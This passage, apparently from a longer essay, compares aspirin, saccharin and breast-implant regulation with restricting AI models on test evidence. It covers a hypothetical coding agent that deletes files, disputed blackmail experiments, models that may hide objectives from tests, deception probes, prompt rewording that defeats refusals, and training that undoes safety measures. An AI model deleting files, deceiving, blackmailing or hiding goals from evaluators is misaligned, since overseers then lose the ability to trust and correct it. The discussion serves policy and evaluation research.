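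A needless warning label would have done much less harm than the lack of a needed one. Parents could switch to acetaminophen, which was as easy to buy and about as cheap. The Committee on the Care of Children warned of overdoses of other medicines and of needless panic. These concerns were legitimate, but far less serious than a disease that killed more than a fifth of its victims. If a false alarm would have been a twentieth as bad as a missed danger, a probability of about 5% that aspirin was dangerous was enough to justify the label. The pediatricians' committee had already called that probability high. Some early restrictions, such as those on saccharin and breast implants, turned out to be mistaken, but in 1982 waiting was the riskier choice.

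### Was it really aspirin?

Some researchers still doubt that aspirin was the main cause. Orlowski, Campbell and Goldstein, in *Reye's syndrome*, examined the records of 49 cases and 94 controls at three Australian children's hospitals. Only 8% of the cases had taken aspirin, compared with 3% of the controls, a difference small enough to be chance. Orlowski later reviewed 26 survivors using stricter criteria and concluded that 18 had been misdiagnosed, including 15 who had inherited metabolic disorders that can look very similar to Reye's syndrome. He suggested that Reye's syndrome had disappeared because doctors learned to recognize these disorders, not because parents stopped giving aspirin.

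BMJ Best Practice, a reference guide for doctors, lists overdiagnosis in earlier years, better metabolic testing and less influenza as possible reasons for the decline in Reye's syndrome, along with the fall in aspirin use. The historian Mark Largent also considers the causal question unclear, according to a Publishers Weekly review of his book about the controversy, *Keep Out of Reach of Children*.

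The Australian results show that children can develop what doctors diagnose as Reye's syndrome without taking aspirin. They are much weaker evidence about aspirin's effect, because so few of the children had taken it that the study could easily have missed a large one. The study's figures give an odds ratio of about 2.7, in the same direction as the American results. The researchers also did not recover influenza virus from any patient, although influenza preceded many of the American cases.

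Misdiagnosis is a poor explanation for the American odds ratios, because misdiagnosed cases would normally make a real association look weaker. Suppose a fraction *f* of the Ohio cases had an unrelated disorder and were as likely to have taken aspirin as the controls, 71% of whom had. Even if every true case had taken aspirin, the overall rate among cases would be 1 − 0.29*f*. The observed rate was 97%, so *f* would be about 10%, or up to roughly 30% allowing for chance. Misdiagnosis could produce the association only if it were more common among children who had taken aspirin, and the Yale team found no such bias large enough to explain it.

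The pattern of the decline also supports the aspirin explanation. In the British Isles, the government did not warn parents until June 1986. Belay and colleagues note that cases fell after that warning, including those most likely to be true Reye's syndrome. Inherited metabolic disorders usually appear before the age of three, but more than half of the reported American patients were between 5 and 14. Children who took aspirin regularly for arthritis also had higher rates of the syndrome.

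The official counts exaggerate the decline in Reye's syndrome. *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* (2000) compares 48 cases reported to CDC over those four years with an estimated 284 hospitalizations. That estimate averages 71 hospitalizations a year, not all of them confirmed cases, which is still far below the 1980 count. Better diagnosis probably explains some of the decline, especially among infants, and reduced aspirin use probably explains most of the rest.

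### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Nobody could ethically have settled the question with a trial that gave aspirin to feverish children at random. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had addressed this kind of situation in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?*, which suggested nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal.

| Viewpoint | Question | Aspirin and Reye's syndrome |
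|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Yes, with odds ratios from about 11 to 35 in the larger or more careful studies |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Yes in the United States, but not clearly in Australia |
| Specificity | Does this exposure go with this disease in particular? | Largely. Cases in Ohio had taken more of no other medicine, but a few cases had taken no aspirin |
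| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, for all 95 Ohio cases who took aspirin |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Arizona cases had taken larger doses than controls, and severity rose with dose |
| Plausibility | Does current biology suggest how it could happen? | To some extent, since salicylates can injure parts of cells that look abnormal in patients |
| Coherence | Does it fit the other known facts? | Mostly, though parents had used aspirin for decades before doctors named the syndrome in 1963 |
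| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? | Yes, but this evidence came only after the warnings |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Weak evidence, from case reports about related drugs |

Hill did not intend the list as a checklist or treat any single item as indispensable. In 1982 the case for causation rested mainly on strength, consistency and temporality. Strength matters because only a powerful hidden factor could produce a large association. Another trait could create an elevenfold risk by itself only if it were at least eleven times as common among children who took aspirin as among those who did not. High fever was the obvious candidate, and the researchers had adjusted for it.

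Hill would not demand plausibility, because "What is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day." He also thought the evidence needed should depend on the action. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replace a probably carcinogenic oil at work on fair evidence. He would need very strong evidence to make people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes they enjoyed. An aspirin label is closest to the morning sickness example, since parents had another drug and lost little by switching.

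### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). Their view, which others now call the Russo–Williamson thesis, is that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs, usually from a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism linking them. A correlation alone might come from a hidden common cause, while a mechanism alone might be too weak to matter, or another process might cancel it out.

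Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, argues in *Exposing the Vanities* (2011) that good comparative studies can establish that a treatment works even if its mechanism is unknown, and that reasoning from mechanisms has often misled doctors. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. A randomized trial then found that patients on some of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Howick still gives weight to mechanistic reasoning when it traces cause to effect without large gaps and accounts for competing processes, but he thinks such reasoning is uncommon.

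Another objection is that researchers relied mostly on population studies to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, years before they could describe in detail how smoke turns a healthy cell cancerous.

Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of how it works. For instance, tobacco tar caused tumors on animals' skin, which suggested that smoke could somehow cause cancer. This version of the thesis is much easier to accept, but it may not add much. A study that convincingly rules out chance, bias and hidden common causes is itself evidence that some process connects aspirin to the disease. If that counts as evidence of a mechanism, the second requirement is partly a demand for stronger evidence of the kind the first already requires.

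In 1982, doctors had some independent evidence that a mechanism existed. Under a microscope, the mitochondria in patients' liver cells, which supply the cells with energy, looked swollen and misshapen. Biochemists had known since the 1950s that salicylates interfere with energy production in mitochondria. So a doctor could suspect that aspirin made an existing injury worse without knowing why a virus had to come first or why most feverish children were unaffected.

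Since then, researchers have learned only a little more about how the syndrome develops. *Potential alternatives in treatment of kawasaki disease*, a recent review, says the process probably involves failing mitochondria but is "not yet fully elucidated". Another, *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*, says the exact cause remains unknown.

If the thesis required a detailed mechanism, it would have ruled out the aspirin warning in 1982 and would still rule it out today. The weaker version would probably have allowed the warning, given the evidence about mitochondria. Even someone who found that evidence too thin could have supported the label, because the thesis is about when a causal claim is established, while the government only had to decide whether to warn parents of a probable danger. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review of drug safety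 in children, also uses aspirin to make the point that regulators can reduce a risk before anyone can explain it.

Not knowing how aspirin caused harm made it harder for the FDA to decide about related drugs. Aspirin breaks down into an acetyl group and salicylate, and other medicines, including some for upset stomachs, contain salicylate without the acetyl group. If the acetyl group caused the harm, those medicines would be safe. In *Labeling for Oral and Rectal Over-the-Counter Drug Products Containing Aspirin* (2003), the FDA acknowledged that it could not tell which part was responsible. It had 15 reports of possible Reye's syndrome in people who had taken a particular stomach medicine, but at least two of them had also taken aspirin. The studies of other salicylates were too small to show whether they were safe.

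The FDA extended the warning to medicines with salicylates as active ingredients anyway, because the disease was so serious. It did not extend it to products such as toothpaste and mint-flavored medicines, which contain only small amounts as flavoring or preservatives. With a mechanistic explanation, the agency could have determined whether the stomach medicines needed a warning.

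## Saccharin and breast implants: restrictions that later evidence undid

The US government waited too long to warn parents about aspirin. It acted sooner on the artificial sweetener saccharin and on silicone breast implants, but later research did not support its main fears about either. Biologists cleared saccharin by working out why it gave rats cancer. Epidemiologists largely cleared implants of causing autoimmune disease by comparing how often women with and without them got sick, but doctors then linked some implants to a rare cancer.

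### Eight hundred diet drinks a day

On March 9, 1977, the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, which American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025) describes as the only artificial sweetener then on the market. The agency had little choice because the Delaney clause, part of a 1958 food law, prohibits any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever its benefits.

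The ban followed a Canadian experiment in which two generations of rats ate a diet containing 5% saccharin. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), a study for Congress, reports that 12 of 45 second-generation males developed bladder tumors, compared with none of 42 males on an ordinary diet. Among first-generation males, 7 of 38 developed tumors, compared with 1 of 36 on the ordinary diet. Females had very few tumors. Two earlier two-generation experiments had also linked high doses to bladder cancer.

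A person would have to drink about 800 diet drinks a day to match the rats' dose, which made the experiment easy to mock. But researchers had good reason to use a high dose, because it makes a real effect easier to detect in a small group. Suppose an additive gives cancer to one user in 10,000. Among 50 million users, 5,000 would get it, yet a test on 50 rats with the same risk would have a 99.5% chance of missing the effect. AI testers do something similar when they put a model under unusual pressure to bring out rare behavior.

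The risk at an ordinary dose is harder to estimate. If risk is proportional to dose, someone who has one diet drink a day has a lifetime risk of about 1 in 3,000, which is 1/800 of the rats' 27% risk. Using a similar assumption, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated 600 to 1,200 additional US cancers a year. It warned that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

A Canadian study of people seemed to support the rat findings. Among 480 men with bladder cancer, 69 had used artificial sweeteners, compared with 43 of 480 similar neighbors, which suggested that users had about 1.6 times the risk. That implied 1,000 to 2,000 sweetener-related US cases a year. But among 152 women with the disease, 18 had used sweeteners, compared with 30 of their neighbors. Taken literally, this would mean sweeteners protected women. A smaller American study found no link in either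 sex.

Dieters and diabetics protested the proposed ban, and in November 1977 Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*. For 18 months, the act stopped the FDA from banning saccharin on the existing evidence. It also required a label warning that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". Congress kept extending the moratorium, including by two years in the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act Amendment of 1983*, and the FDA dropped its proposal in 1991.

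### Why the rats got tumors

A National Academy of Sciences committee had suggested that an impurity, bladder stones or parasites might have caused the tumors in the earlier experiments. The Canadian researchers ruled out the impurity by removing it. The stone theory also seemed wrong in 1977, although it was close to the truth. In one earlier experiment, the rats with stones were not the ones with tumors, and rats that ate a different sodium salt had no additional tumors.

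IARC's *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999), an evaluation by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, gives the explanation that most scientists now accept. High doses of sodium saccharin cause a solid containing calcium phosphate to form in a rat's urine. The solid injures the lining of the bladder, and the cells multiply to repair it, which makes tumors more likely. The solid forms only in urine that is not too acidic and has high levels of calcium phosphate and protein, a combination that seems to be unique to rats. Male rats have especially high levels of protein in their urine, which may partly explain why they had most of the tumors.

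Some of the best evidence for this came from changing the animals' diet. The acid form of saccharin puts about as much saccharin into the urine as the sodium form, but it did not injure the bladder, so saccharin alone was not enough to cause the damage. High doses of several other sodium salts produced the same solid. Doses that caused abnormal cell growth in rats did not cause it in mice, hamsters or guinea pigs.

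The explanation undermines the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. If the solid forms only above some threshold, one diet drink a day carries no risk from this process, rather than 1/800 of the rats' risk. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment*, a 1996 review, reports evidence of such a threshold for the cell damage and growth.

Larger human studies had already failed to confirm the Canadian result, but they could not rule out a small risk, which matters when tens of millions of people use a product. Only the mechanistic explanation gave regulators a good reason to disregard the rat tumors. The National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens* explains that the program removed saccharin from its list because the tumors arose in ways "not relevant to humans" and human studies did not suggest a hazard. President Clinton signed the repeal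 of the warning label on December 21, 2000, according to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin*.

In 1997 the program's scientific advisers had voted 4 to 3 against removing saccharin from the list, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. The National Toxicology Program acknowledges that it can't exclude a small risk for some groups, such as heavy users. The explanation for the tumors also isn't fully consistent, since IARC lists highly concentrated urine among the conditions for the solid to form, while the American program associates the tumors with dilute urine. But regulators have since become more confident. In 2024 EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, raised the acceptable daily intake from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in its *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium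 salts (E 954)*.

### Was the saccharin warning a mistake?

Because the ban never took effect, the restriction did fairly little harm. Some people worried needlessly, and saccharin makers lost customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens* reports that aspartame quickly dominated the market after 1981, partly because it tasted better and partly because people feared saccharin caused cancer. It is unclear how much a ban would have harmed users' health, since in 1977 nobody had tested whether calorie-free sweeteners improved it.

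The warning turned out to be unnecessary, but that doesn't make it a bad decision. In 1977 officials had three experiments with consistent results, one worrying study of people and no convincing alternative explanation. The label was also literally true. The rats on saccharin did weigh much less than the others, a sign that the dose was disrupting their bodies more generally. That justified some doubt and further investigation, but not an assumption that people were safe.

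The case for a ban was weaker. Saccharin was one of the weakest carcinogens ever detected in rats, and diabetics had no substitute, so a ban had a much larger *F* than a label. The Delaney clause did not let the FDA take that into account, but Congress could and did, and its compromise was better than the ban.

But Congress kept the label too long. The 1977 law allowed the health secretary to revise or remove it as knowledge changed. Researchers had published most of the reassuring human studies by 1985, and the explanation for the rat tumors was well developed by the mid-1990s, but the label remained until 2000.

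### The implant restrictions of 1992

Surgeons began using silicone gel breast implants in the early 1960s. The FDA gained authority over medical devices only in 1976, and it let implants stay on sale while it decided what evidence to demand. By 1992 roughly a million American women had them.

Meanwhile, doctors had described women who developed connective-tissue diseases, such as lupus and scleroderma, after getting implants. In these diseases the immune system often attacks the body's own tissues. Australian doctors reported three cases in 1982, and more reports followed. In December 1991 a jury awarded $7.3 million to a woman who blamed her illness on implants from Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer. Internal company documents from the lawsuit then reached the FDA.

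In January 1992 the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, asked surgeons to stop using silicone gel implants while experts reviewed the new information. In April he allowed the implants again, mainly for reconstruction after breast cancer and for similar needs. Women who wanted implants to enlarge their breasts could get them only in a limited number of clinical trials.

Like the reports of suicides among chatbot users, the case reports were weak evidence that implants caused disease. At a background rate of about 1%, around 10,000 of a million women with implants would have a connective-tissue disease by coincidence. But Kessler argued that the law required manufacturers to demonstrate safety, and that after almost 30 years they still could not say how often implants leaked or broke. He did not claim to have shown that implants caused disease, so his decision had more in common with Anthropic's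 precautions for Claude Opus 4 than with a recall for a known defect.

### The women who were counted

Researchers began to publish better evidence two years later. Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared women with implants to other women from the same Minnesota county. Jorge Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues used a long-running study of nurses, and Charles Hennekens and colleagues surveyed almost 400,000 female health professionals.

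| Study | Women with implants | Relative risk of connective-tissue disease | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues, 1994 | 749 | 1.06 | 0.34 to 2.97 |
| Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues, 1995 | 1,183 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Hennekens and colleagues, 1996 | 10,830 | 1.24 | 1.08 to 1.41 |

The Mayo Clinic study was too small to rule out even a doubling of the risk. The largest study found a small increase, but it relied on women's own reports of their diagnoses, collected during years of alarming publicity.

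In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed all the evidence and found no convincing link between implants and systemic disease. The committee's main safety concern was local problems such as ruptures, painful hardening and repeat operations. Nearly a quarter of the Mayo Clinic women had needed further surgery for complications.

The studies showed that women with implants did not get these diseases noticeably more often, so the committee did not need to know how silicone behaves inside the body. Some scientists had proposed that leaking silicone provokes the immune system, which was plausible enough to persuade juries.

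In November 2006 the FDA approved silicone gel implants from two companies for breast reconstruction and, in women aged 22 or older, for enlargement. It required each company to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. Whether the implants cause systemic disease is still not completely settled. In 2018 Christopher Coroneos and colleagues analyzed data on nearly 100,000 women from such studies and reported higher rates of several autoimmune diseases. The FDA disagreed with their conclusions, citing inconsistent data and the many women who had dropped out.

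### Was the implant restriction a mistake?

The FDA's restriction on silicone implants did moderate harm, because most women who wanted larger breasts could still get implants filled with salt water, and cancer patients could still get silicone. The fear around the restriction did more harm. Some women had implants removed that had nothing wrong with them, and hundreds of thousands registered claims for compensation. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995. The restriction probably encouraged the lawsuits, but juries and lawyers also treated case reports as proof that the implants caused illness, which the FDA had not done.

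Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected in 1992 that the FDA's decision was paternalistic and would frighten women who already had implants, which it did. The FDA also treated the implants as too uncertain for healthy women but acceptable for cancer patients, which seemed odd, although someone can reasonably accept more risk for a larger benefit. The decision was defensible in 1992 because the manufacturers knew so little about their own product.

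The FDA's reasons for continuing the restriction changed. In 2003 its advisers voted 9 to 6 to approve one company's implants, but the agency refused, mainly because it wanted longer-term data on ruptures. That concern was legitimate, but it differed from the fear that had made implants notorious.

### A different danger

In 1997 doctors described a case of anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system, next to a woman's breast implant. The FDA knew of about 60 such cases worldwide by 2011, when it first warned of a possible link.

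Sixty cases of this lymphoma were much stronger evidence than thousands of cases of connective-tissue disease, because this cancer almost never occurs in the breast. The FDA estimated that about 3 in 100 million women without implants develop it there each year. At that rate, 10 million women with implants would have about four cases in 14 years.

Later reports linked the disease to implants with a rough, textured surface. By July 2019 the FDA had counted 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide. At least 481 of the patients had implants from one company, Allergan. The FDA estimated that Allergan's Biocell textured implants carried about six times the risk of other textured implants on the US market, and asked the company to recall them. It did not advise women without symptoms to have their implants removed, because surgery has its own risks. Researchers suspect that bacteria or chronic inflammation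 contribute to the disease, but they have not established how it starts.

The FDA restricted implants in 1992 because of their silicone filling, but the lymphoma depends on a textured surface, which saline implants can also have. The lymphoma therefore does not justify the 1992 decision, and women who switched to saline implants were not necessarily safer.

### When a test result carries over to real use

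The Canadian researchers were right that saccharin caused tumors in their rats, but it was a mistake to expect the same process in people. Likewise, an AI test can show that a model misbehaves in an artificial setting, as in the disputed blackmail scenarios, without showing that it would misbehave in ordinary work.

AI testers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can test the same system that customers will use, rather than a different species. A capability found in testing therefore usually carries over. A model that writes working attack code in a laboratory can write it elsewhere, unless safeguards or missing tools prevent it. A propensity is less certain to carry over because, like the rat tumors, it may depend on something that exists only in the test.

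The National Toxicology Program also removed ethyl acrylate, an ingredient of paints and latex, from the list. The chemical had caused stomach tumors in rats and mice when researchers pumped high concentrations into their stomachs through a tube, but animals that inhaled it or drank it in water did not get tumors. The program removed it because the tumors appeared only at doses that badly irritated the stomach, and people are unlikely to swallow that much for long.

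Suppose that the coding agent from the first section deleted files in 27 of 100 test runs, but that the testers had filled the disk to 99% and given the agent one minute to finish. Several kinds of evidence could show whether customers should expect the same behavior:

- **Smaller doses.** The testers can free up disk space and extend the deadline in steps. If the agent still deletes files under conditions that customers often have, the result carries over. If it stops, they need many more runs to show that deletions are rare.
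- **Irrelevant changes.** They can rename the files, reword the task or have another team build a new test. A result that survives such changes is less likely to come from a quirk of the original set-up.
- **The trigger in real use.** If a nearly full disk causes the deletions, the company can count how many customers have one. This is the equivalent of checking whether human urine resembles rat urine.
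- **Real sessions.** The company can replay customers' past tasks and search its logs for deletions, as long as it also counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

The search should cover related behaviors as well as the exact one seen in the test. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the drug diethylstilbestrol caused liver cancer in animals but cancer of the reproductive organs in women. Similarly, an agent that deletes files in a test might overwrite backups in real use.

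Testers can also check how well a type of test has predicted real harm in the past. In the 1970s, researchers ran several hundred chemicals with known effects through the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. About 90% of the carcinogens tested positive, and about 90% of the noncarcinogens tested negative. If one in ten untested chemicals is a carcinogen, the test would correctly flag 90 out of 1,000 chemicals and wrongly flag 90 others. A positive result would be right only half the time, which is enough to justify more testing but rarely enough for a ban. AI developers could build a similar record by running new tests on older models whose behavior in real use they already know.

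### How false alarms get corrected

A missed danger eventually harms people, but a false alarm can go unnoticed because a restriction may prevent the research that would disprove it. If the FDA had removed every implant from the market and nobody had followed the women who already had one, it might never have learned that the main fear was mistaken. Instead, researchers could study those women, and the clinical trials supplied data on new implants. Saccharin stayed on sale, so researchers could keep studying the people who used it.

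An AI developer that withdraws a model can preserve the same opportunity by keeping a copy for testing and giving outside researchers access to it. If it is safe enough, the developer can also let a small group of monitored customers keep using the model.

Someone also has to ask for the correction. Industry groups petitioned to remove saccharin and ethyl acrylate from the federal list. They had a financial interest in the outcome, but the program's scientists could check their evidence. The developer of a restricted AI model will usually have the strongest motive to show that the restriction was a false alarm, but it can do so convincingly only if others can repeat its tests.

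## Proposals to require an explanation first, and the replies

Saccharin carried a cancer warning for 23 years because of tumors that turned out to be peculiar to rats. A critic of AI restrictions could draw the lesson that officials should find out why a test went badly before they act on it. In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

1. A restriction needs a justified prediction that the system would cause harm in use.
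2. Test results predict what happens in use only if someone has a causal theory that connects the two.
3. For an AI model, that theory has to be mechanistic, because nothing else reveals which changes in circumstances will change the model's behavior.

If all three premises are true, nobody should restrict a model over its test results until researchers can explain them. Researchers can rarely explain dangerous behavior in a leading model, so almost no test result would justify a restriction. Anyone who rejects this requirement has to find a fault in at least one of the premises.

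### Does a restriction need a prediction of harm?

A restriction deprives people of something, so whoever imposes it should expect to prevent some harm. This premise is false if it means that harm must be more likely than not, because by the inequality from the first section, a low probability can be enough when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. If the official needs only a well-founded estimate of the probability, the premise is true, but then a test only has to show that harm is likely enough to justify the restriction, not establish what will happen in use.

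Sometimes the evidence comes from actual use, so nobody has to extrapolate from a test. Waymo's cars had already driven into closed lanes on public freeways when California barred them. The state only had to assume that the same software would keep doing so on similar roads.

### Do tests predict use?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a good case in *Beyond Benchmarks* that tests need a causal theory behind them. They compare AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers per hour to withstand slower ones, because they know how speed, acceleration and construction affect the result. Nobody has such a theory for a language model, so nobody knows in advance which changes to a prompt are harmless.

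To show how much this matters, the researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, ten from each of 16 categories. They worded each request in 20 ways, changing details such as capitalization and the opening phrase but not the substance. They gave every version to 11 open models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal.

For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. A gap of 20 points is serious, since a model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests in one wording and 70% in another fails three times as often in the second. In the median case, 11 of 45 paired comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about two. The models had only 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of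 late 2026 may vary less.

These results weaken certificates of safety much more than findings of danger. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to smuggle drugs when asked in lower case but complies when asked in capitals. A tester who tried only lower case would certify a dangerous model, while one who tried only capitals would correctly conclude that users can get the instructions, because users can type capitals too.

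A reported failure rate can be too high or too low, depending on how the prompts are worded. A tester who reports that a model fails 30% of the time may have chosen an unusually bad wording, which matters if the case for a restriction depends on the rate. Testers can address this with the researchers' own method of trying many wordings and reporting the spread, which doesn't require an account of the model's internals.

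The premise is still partly right. As with saccharin, a tester needs some reason to think that a test resembles use. When customers will use the same model as the testers, the reason can simply be that they send similar prompts. This is an assumption about causes, but a modest one that the developer can check against its logs.

Stanovsky and colleagues want limits that depend on what people use a system for, whatever its benchmark scores, and they don't conclude that governments should wait to set them. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, driving and legal decisions, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs. Lower-risk tools, such as summarizers and image generators, would need only warnings and disclaimers. Because they distrust benchmarks, they would keep fully autonomous systems out of whole fields, a broader restriction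 than most regulators have attempted.

### Does the theory have to be mechanistic?

Testers can often learn what causes a failure without looking inside the model, as in the examples of the year trigger and the full disk. They learn only about the circumstances they varied, but that may be enough for a restriction.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a blanket requirement of explainability for medical AI, pointing out that doctors have long used treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium steadies patients' moods for reasons that are still unclear. Like Howick, London warned that theories can mislead doctors. Surgeons long favored removing as much breast tissue as possible to stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory behind this was wrong. London concluded that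 where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing of a treatment's effects matters more than an account of how it works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of unexplained AI, calls this the best objection to its own argument.

London was defending the use of unexplained systems, but the reasoning applies at least as well to restricting them. If good trials can justify giving patients a drug that nobody can explain, they can also justify withdrawing it. Doctors used aspirin without knowing how it worked, for example, and the FDA later required a warning on it without an explanation of the harm.

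Drugs and AI models differ in how well trial results carry over. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes a reply to London's argument that makes this point. People often take the results of drug trials to hold outside the trial, but a model may perform much worse at another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. This is mainly a reason to doubt that a good result will hold in a new place. A bad result at one hospital may also not justify a ban at all of them, though a regulator could find out by testing the model elsewhere.

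London discusses an example of what an explanation can add. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. The ratings were correct because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and adjust. London proposed limiting any such model to the specific task it was tested on. This restriction requires knowing where the data came from rather than how the network computes its answer.

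The Russo–Williamson thesis, which requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation, is also easier to satisfy for AI than it was for aspirin. Its weaker version requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and nobody doubts that some process inside a model turns the prompt into the output.

The demand for a mechanistic theory is most convincing when the worry is a hidden objective. If a model behaves well in every test because it is waiting for a better opportunity, rewording the prompts may never expose it, and by Liu's theorem the transcripts alone can't rule this out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example, in which auditors worry that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With transcripts alone, they can only collect examples in which it doesn't, but access to the activations lets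 them check whether a classifier can tell a conservative user from a liberal one. If it can't, the model probably has no such information to act on, unless the classifier was too weak to find it.

In both examples, though, the auditors are trying to show that something is absent. An official who restricts a model because it has misbehaved doesn't need to show that.

### Limiting what behavioral evidence can prove

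Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioral evidence. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments and concluded that these rely on assurances, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that outside evaluators cannot check. They checked their readings of only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, so some of their readings may be wrong. They call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the evidence for it, or if that kind of evidence cannot support it.

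They classify behavioral evidence alone as sufficient to show that a capability is present and to set bounds on bias, but insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or that it does not deceive.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot for those harder claims. A developer might claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe that recognizes such requests, an experiment that disables the components responsible for refusing, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the result, even if it was a failure. They think probes and some of the smaller experiments are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet feasible on the largest models.

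Proponents are encouraged by probes that, in one study, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive responses in a million and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A developer could sensibly use it to choose which responses to inspect, but a regulator couldn't justify restricting a model on its readings alone.

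Seth and Sankarapu mainly have permission to deploy in mind, but their proposed cap on behavioral evidence would unexpectedly lead to either more restrictions or less ambitious laws. If clean test results can't show that a model has no hidden objective, a regulator that requires proof of this has to refuse permission or drop the requirement. The cap would not be a reason to ignore a test in which a model wrote a working attack.

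Careless drafting could still have that result. If a law limited the weight of behavioral evidence without qualification, a developer could cite it in court against a suspension based on a reproducible failure. Legislators could avoid this by applying the cap only to claims that a model is safe. They would also have to decide how to treat evidence that a model does deceive, which Seth and Sankarapu's classification doesn't cover. A reproducible case would show that the model can produce deceptive statements, but its motive might remain unclear, as in the blackmail experiments.

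### Permission without an explanation

Konrad, Adam and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), published the same month. They value internal evidence but think it is a fallacy to make it the decisive test for deployment. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's mind before letting the surgeon operate. Exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, malpractice law and the power to withdraw a license protect patients. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. In a clinical study they cite, researchers found a 53-point gap between how well they could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected it.

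They propose six conditions instead. The last column below works out what each would mean for a restriction.

| Condition | What a deployment needs | Consequence for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain scope | Permission for a stated use, not for the model in general | A regulator can end one use and leave the rest alone |
| Independent checks | Outputs that someone other than the developer can check | Other people can confirm the failure |
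| Monitoring | A plan to detect failures and changes after release | Regulators learn of failures sooner |
| Accountability | A named party who is responsible | The regulator knows who must comply |
| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal | Developers and customers should be able to appeal too |
| Revocation | Triggers and procedures for withdrawal, set in advance | The regulator can act quickly without improvising |

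A deployment that fails any one condition gets no permission. The revocation condition is the most useful here, and it calls for published thresholds, a named decision-maker and a record of how quickly that person acts once a system crosses a threshold. The triggers would be incidents and failures, so a regulator could withdraw permission on behavioral evidence alone. The government had no such arrangement in place when it suspended Fable 5.

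A regulator that applied the six conditions strictly would probably restrict more AI systems than regulators do today. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, criminal justice and autonomous systems as high, medium or low on each condition, and every field gets at least one "low". In medicine the weak point is monitoring. A review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had approved found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62 of them. If a low rating counted as a failure, AI would have to leave all five fields until someone corrected the weak points. But the ratings describe each field's rules, not individual products, so a careful hospital could pass by doing more than the law requires.

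Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. They call such evidence necessary where no other signal is reliable, and on that point they agree with Seth and Sankarapu.

### Knowing what to fix

Another argument for waiting is that nobody can choose the right repair without knowing the cause. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that the main repair a black-box audit makes possible is further training on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place or create a new one. To show that safety training can be shallow, they cite studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety measures by training it on a small number of harmful examples.

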